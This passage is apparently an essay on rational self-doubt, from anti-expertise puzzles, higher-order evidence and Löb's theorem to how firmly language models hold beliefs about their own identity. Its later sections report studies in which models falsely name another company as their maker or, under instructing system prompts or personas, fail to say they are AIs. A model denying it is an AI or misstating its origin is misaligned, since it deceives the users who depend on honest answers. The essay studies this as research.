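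If she leans toward rain, she gives it more than a 50% chance, and so gives less than a 50% chance to being wrong about it. As long as she knows which way she leans, she can't coherently think that she is probably wrong. With many opinions, the limit on how wrong she can think she is depends on how confident she is. If her confidence averages 90%, she must expect a tenth of her opinions to be wrong. She can then give at most a 20% chance to half or more of them being wrong, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected share above a tenth. Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is.

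None of this is a reason to ignore one's track record. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, quotes Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who studies Professor Z's track record and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga give her much the same advice as they give the anti-expert about rain: she should keep the evidence and change her opinions about geology, since her past record is evidence that they are mistaken.

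How the forecaster should change her beliefs depends on where her errors come from. If only her first hunches are usually wrong, she can predict the opposite of each one and be right 80% of the time. If whatever she finally believes is also usually wrong, she has to suspend judgment.

Philosophers have invented a harder case in which even suspending judgment doesn't help. A neurologist puts on a device that reliably makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if they aren't. If she suspends judgment, she doesn't believe that her brain is in that state, so it must be in that state. Earl Conee thinks she may still suspend judgment without drawing that conclusion. Sorensen thinks no rational person could avoid so simple an inference. He advises her to refuse to believe that the device works on her, however good the evidence is.

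Sorensen is recommending a very strongly protected belief here. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, argues that Sorensen's way out won't always work, because a person can get into the same trouble with no evidence to reject. He uses the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything the thinker believes and wants at that moment, including the thought itself. Anyone who believes it is wrong. But someone who doesn't believe it can see that she isn't in the state the belief would have been about, so it would seem to be true after all. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues by contrast that for real people it is sometimes more rational to consider oneself an anti-expert.

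These puzzles depend on a very unusual device or thought. Suspending judgment is enough for the forecaster with a bad record, so she has no excuse for refusing to believe that record.

Ordinary unreliability is easier to live with but surprisingly hard to describe. In another of Egan and Elga's examples, a teacher with a failing memory believes that a student is called Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. Say that this is 20 times as likely if she isn't Sarah. If the teacher began at 99%, his confidence falls to 83%. If he had already allowed for his memory and begun at 90%, it falls to 31%. As with the anti-expert, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-doubt objects that this doesn't explain how news about his memory should lower his confidence from 99% to 90%. One approach it describes, which Dawid's Denver forecaster never took, is to treat oneself like a measuring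 instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability.

### Using the suspect faculty to clear itself

If the forecaster hasn't slept, she has reason to doubt how she interpreted her data, even if every reading was correct. Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence, unlike evidence of a faulty feed, which casts doubt on the data themselves. The altitude in the case of Amelia, the pilot, is another example of higher-order evidence.

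The clearest example in *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) is a drug that ruins people's reasoning about simple logic puzzles. It affects 80% of people, who nearly always get the answers wrong but feel normal. The other 20% are immune. Suppose someone solves a puzzle, feels sure of the answer, and then hears that the drug was in their coffee. In fact they are immune, and their answer is right.

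Say that an affected person gets 2% of the puzzles right and an immune person gets them all. If I set my own reasoning aside, the chance that my answer is right is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 22%. If I rely on my reasoning instead, I can see that the answer is right. Right answers come mostly from immune people, so the chance that I am immune is 0.2/0.216, or 93%. My estimate that I am immune has risen from 20% to 93% using only my own reasoning. An affected person who was equally sure of a wrong answer could reason the same way.

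As with Amelia, Christensen thinks I have to put my original reasons aside, at least to some extent. He calls this bracketing, and admits it has a drawback: I have to give up my confidence even though the puzzle logically implies my answer and I can see that it does. A juror with overwhelming evidence against a suspect is in the same position if she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts how she weighs explanations. If she learns instead that the suspect has an identical twin, she has nothing to bracket, because she can use her ordinary reasoning to work out how the twin affects the case.

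In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a slower way of reaching the same bad conclusion, called bootstrapping. A driver who has never checked her fuel gauge sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She notes that the gauge was right this time. She does this every day for a month and concludes that the gauge is extremely reliable. But a gauge agrees with its own reading whether it works or not. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1 every time, so a month of agreement should not change her confidence in the gauge. An agent makes the same mistake when it writes a conclusion in its notes and later cites the notes in support of it.

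Real cases are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on paradoxes describes how the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets and left out some drops whose values fell far outside the plausible range. This made his result more precise, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1923. A historian who read the notebooks in 1978 was shocked by how much contrary data had gone unreported. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks that cleaning up data this way is viciously circular. A defender can reply that when a jigsaw puzzle has pieces from another box mixed in, a complete picture is good reason to set the leftover pieces aside.

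Millikan was right to leave out a drop if he had some sign, apart from its value, that the measurement had gone wrong. If the value was the only sign, he produced part of the agreement among the remaining drops by leaving that one out, and he shouldn't have become more confident because of that agreement. The forecaster can discard a miss if a technician finds a fault in the feed, but not if the miss is her only evidence of the fault.

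### The limits of self-trust

Some trust in oneself seems unavoidable. Several philosophers treat this principle as undeniable: supposing that my confidence in some claim is n, my confidence in that claim should be n. If I violate it, I hold an opinion that I myself think is too strong or too weak.

Christensen's 2007 paper gives a counterexample to the principle. Suppose psychologists convince me that most people raised in my culture have a slight messiah complex, and that I probably assign a probability of 0.0001 to being the Messiah. Millions of people share that degree of confidence, so even if I have it, the chance that I am the Messiah must be below one in a million. I should then think that my confidence is at least a hundred times too high. The principle would follow if I were coherent and perfectly sure what my opinions are, but Christensen doubts that even an ideally rational agent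 should be that sure what its opinions are.

There is still disagreement about whether someone can rationally keep a belief she thinks it is irrational to hold. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, argues that she sometimes can, but not on the grounds that her beliefs look more accurate to her than the alternatives.

Mathematical logic sets a stricter limit on a reasoner that works by proof. Such a reasoner might want to adopt the rule "if I can prove a statement, it is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can already prove P itself. The rule therefore adds nothing when P is already provable, and a system that adopted it for every statement could prove every statement, including contradictions.

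The proof uses a statement L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians know how to build statements like this in arithmetic. The system reasons as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable.
2. Putting these together gives a proof of P, since P is what L promises if L is provable.
3. By the rule, if P is provable, P is true.
4. So if L is provable, P is true. But that is exactly what L states, so L has now been proved.
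5. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

If P is "0 = 1", a system that could prove "if I prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that all its proofs are trustworthy. They may still be trustworthy, and a stronger system can often prove that they are, but the same question then arises about the stronger system.

Löb's theorem is about proof, but a reasoner can trust itself a good deal without being certain. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them. The probabilities are prices in a simulated market where traders bet on the statements. The program sets these prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

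This gives the program two properties that are hard to combine in other ways. In the long run, it never gives probability zero to a statement that its axioms can't disprove, so it doesn't become dogmatic about open questions. It also comes to rely on its future probabilities. Roughly, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 80%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 80%. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit from the difference. This is close to the martingale property, with the program treating its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones.

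The program can also handle a milder problem related to the anti-expert's. One example is a statement that amounts to "today's price for this statement is below 80%". If the price is clearly below 80%, the statement is true and the price is too low, but if the price is clearly above 80%, the statement is false and the price is too high. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 80%, and no efficient trader can exploit the tiny difference that remains.

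The program's trust in itself is justified in an artificially safe setting, where its future self always runs the same procedure and nobody can tamper with it. The program is also far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that an agent can trust itself while remaining correctable, at least about mathematics.

### What should a developer hold fixed?

A developer who gives a language model a self-description has to decide how firmly the model should keep it. Models often give up correct answers when someone contradicts them, and any user can talk a model into being something else if it gives up its self-description as easily. If the model never gives up the description, nobody can correct it during a conversation when the description is wrong or out of date. The developer could still retrain the model, but would first have to notice the mistake.

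Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates Claude's values from questions about its nature. Under it, Claude should resist attempts to destabilize its values or sense of self through pressure, role-play or appeals to a different "true self". But Claude may explore what it is with an open mind, and Anthropic says it is very uncertain whether Claude has moral status. The reasoning is that Claude, like people, can stay committed to its values without settling what a self is. Claude may take on a persona with another name, but it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

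OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, used to tell models how to discuss whether they are conscious. The 2025 text told them not to make confident claims either way and, if pressed, to say that the question is debated. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, leaving more to the model's judgment. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and the others include honesty and transparency.

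Anthropic's document treats a steady sense of self as part of the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, while OpenAI's framework starts from what people want the model to do. The difference matters less for plain facts, because both companies ask their models to be honest. An instruction can determine which name a model goes by, but it can't make the model human.

Anthropic's separation makes sense because a value isn't a prediction. No observation could refute Claude's commitment to honesty the way a calendar can refute "it is still 2024". The risk is that a model trained to resist challenges to its values will also resist corrections of fact, because a user who points out that it has the wrong date may sound similar to one who tells it to find its true self.

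In practice, many models don't consistently state even plain facts about themselves. Krishna and Jain tested most of their sixteen models in 120 conversations each, with up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate of direct false claims, at 82%, or 96% if hedged and role-played answers also count. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever made direct false claims. When models named the wrong company, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

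The questions contained no good evidence that another company had made the model, so the false answers weren't a response to evidence. But Krishna and Jain disguised their questions because they expected models to do well on plain ones, so the answers may not show what a model would say if someone asked it plainly. Another model judged the answers, and a manual check showed that the judging model didn't consistently separate direct claims from indirect ones.

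*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding just one claim fixed across all personas. Whenever a user directly asks whether they are talking to an AI, the model should clearly say yes. A model playing a companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that question is about a role, but it may not answer yes to "Are you a human?". Users who enjoy the role-play can continue it, and anyone who needs to know whether they are talking to an AI can find out by asking.

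They prefer this to a label on the screen, which the company running a service can leave out and a telephone call can't show. They also tested how far current models already behave this way, using 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Models often disclosed that they were AIs when their system prompt simply called them assistants, but much less often when they were playing a character. Some system prompts that told them to hide it suppressed disclosure almost entirely.

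A model that follows this rule is firm without being dogmatic. A system prompt that tells the model to say it is human is an order and not evidence that it is human, so it gives the model no reason to change its belief. In Diep's study, by contrast, one sentence of permission in the prompt made most of the neurosurgeon personas' answers honest.

### A test for firmness

A model is right to hold firm if its response depends on the quality of the evidence and not only on which claim is being challenged. A tester could measure this by varying the evidence against one claim, then using the same evidence against different claims.

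Suppose a model is 95% sure that company A made it. A user says, without any support, that company B did, and users are twice as likely to say this when it is true. Later the model gets a record from the service that runs it, and the record names B. Such a record is 200 times as likely if B made the model as if A did. As in the puzzle experiment, the tester also asks about a different model, starting from the same 95% and using the same kind of record. The table shows the probability the model should assign to company A after each piece of evidence, taken separately, and what three less sensible models would do.

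| | User's bare claim | Service record | Same record about another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Gives in to any assertion | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Yields to nothing | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Protects claims about itself | 95% | 95% | 9% |

When the user offers only a claim, the first and last models are hard to tell apart, and a developer might reasonably be pleased with both. The difference between them becomes clear when the record is also available.

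A model should hold some beliefs about itself more firmly than others. It has far better reason to think that it is an AI than that a particular company made it, so the same contrary record should weaken the first belief much less. The record should come through a channel that the user can't write to, since a model may reasonably doubt anything pasted into the chat.

The tester can then withdraw the evidence. If the record turns out to have belonged to a different server, the model should go back to about 95%. A model that stays at 9% wasn't relying on the record.
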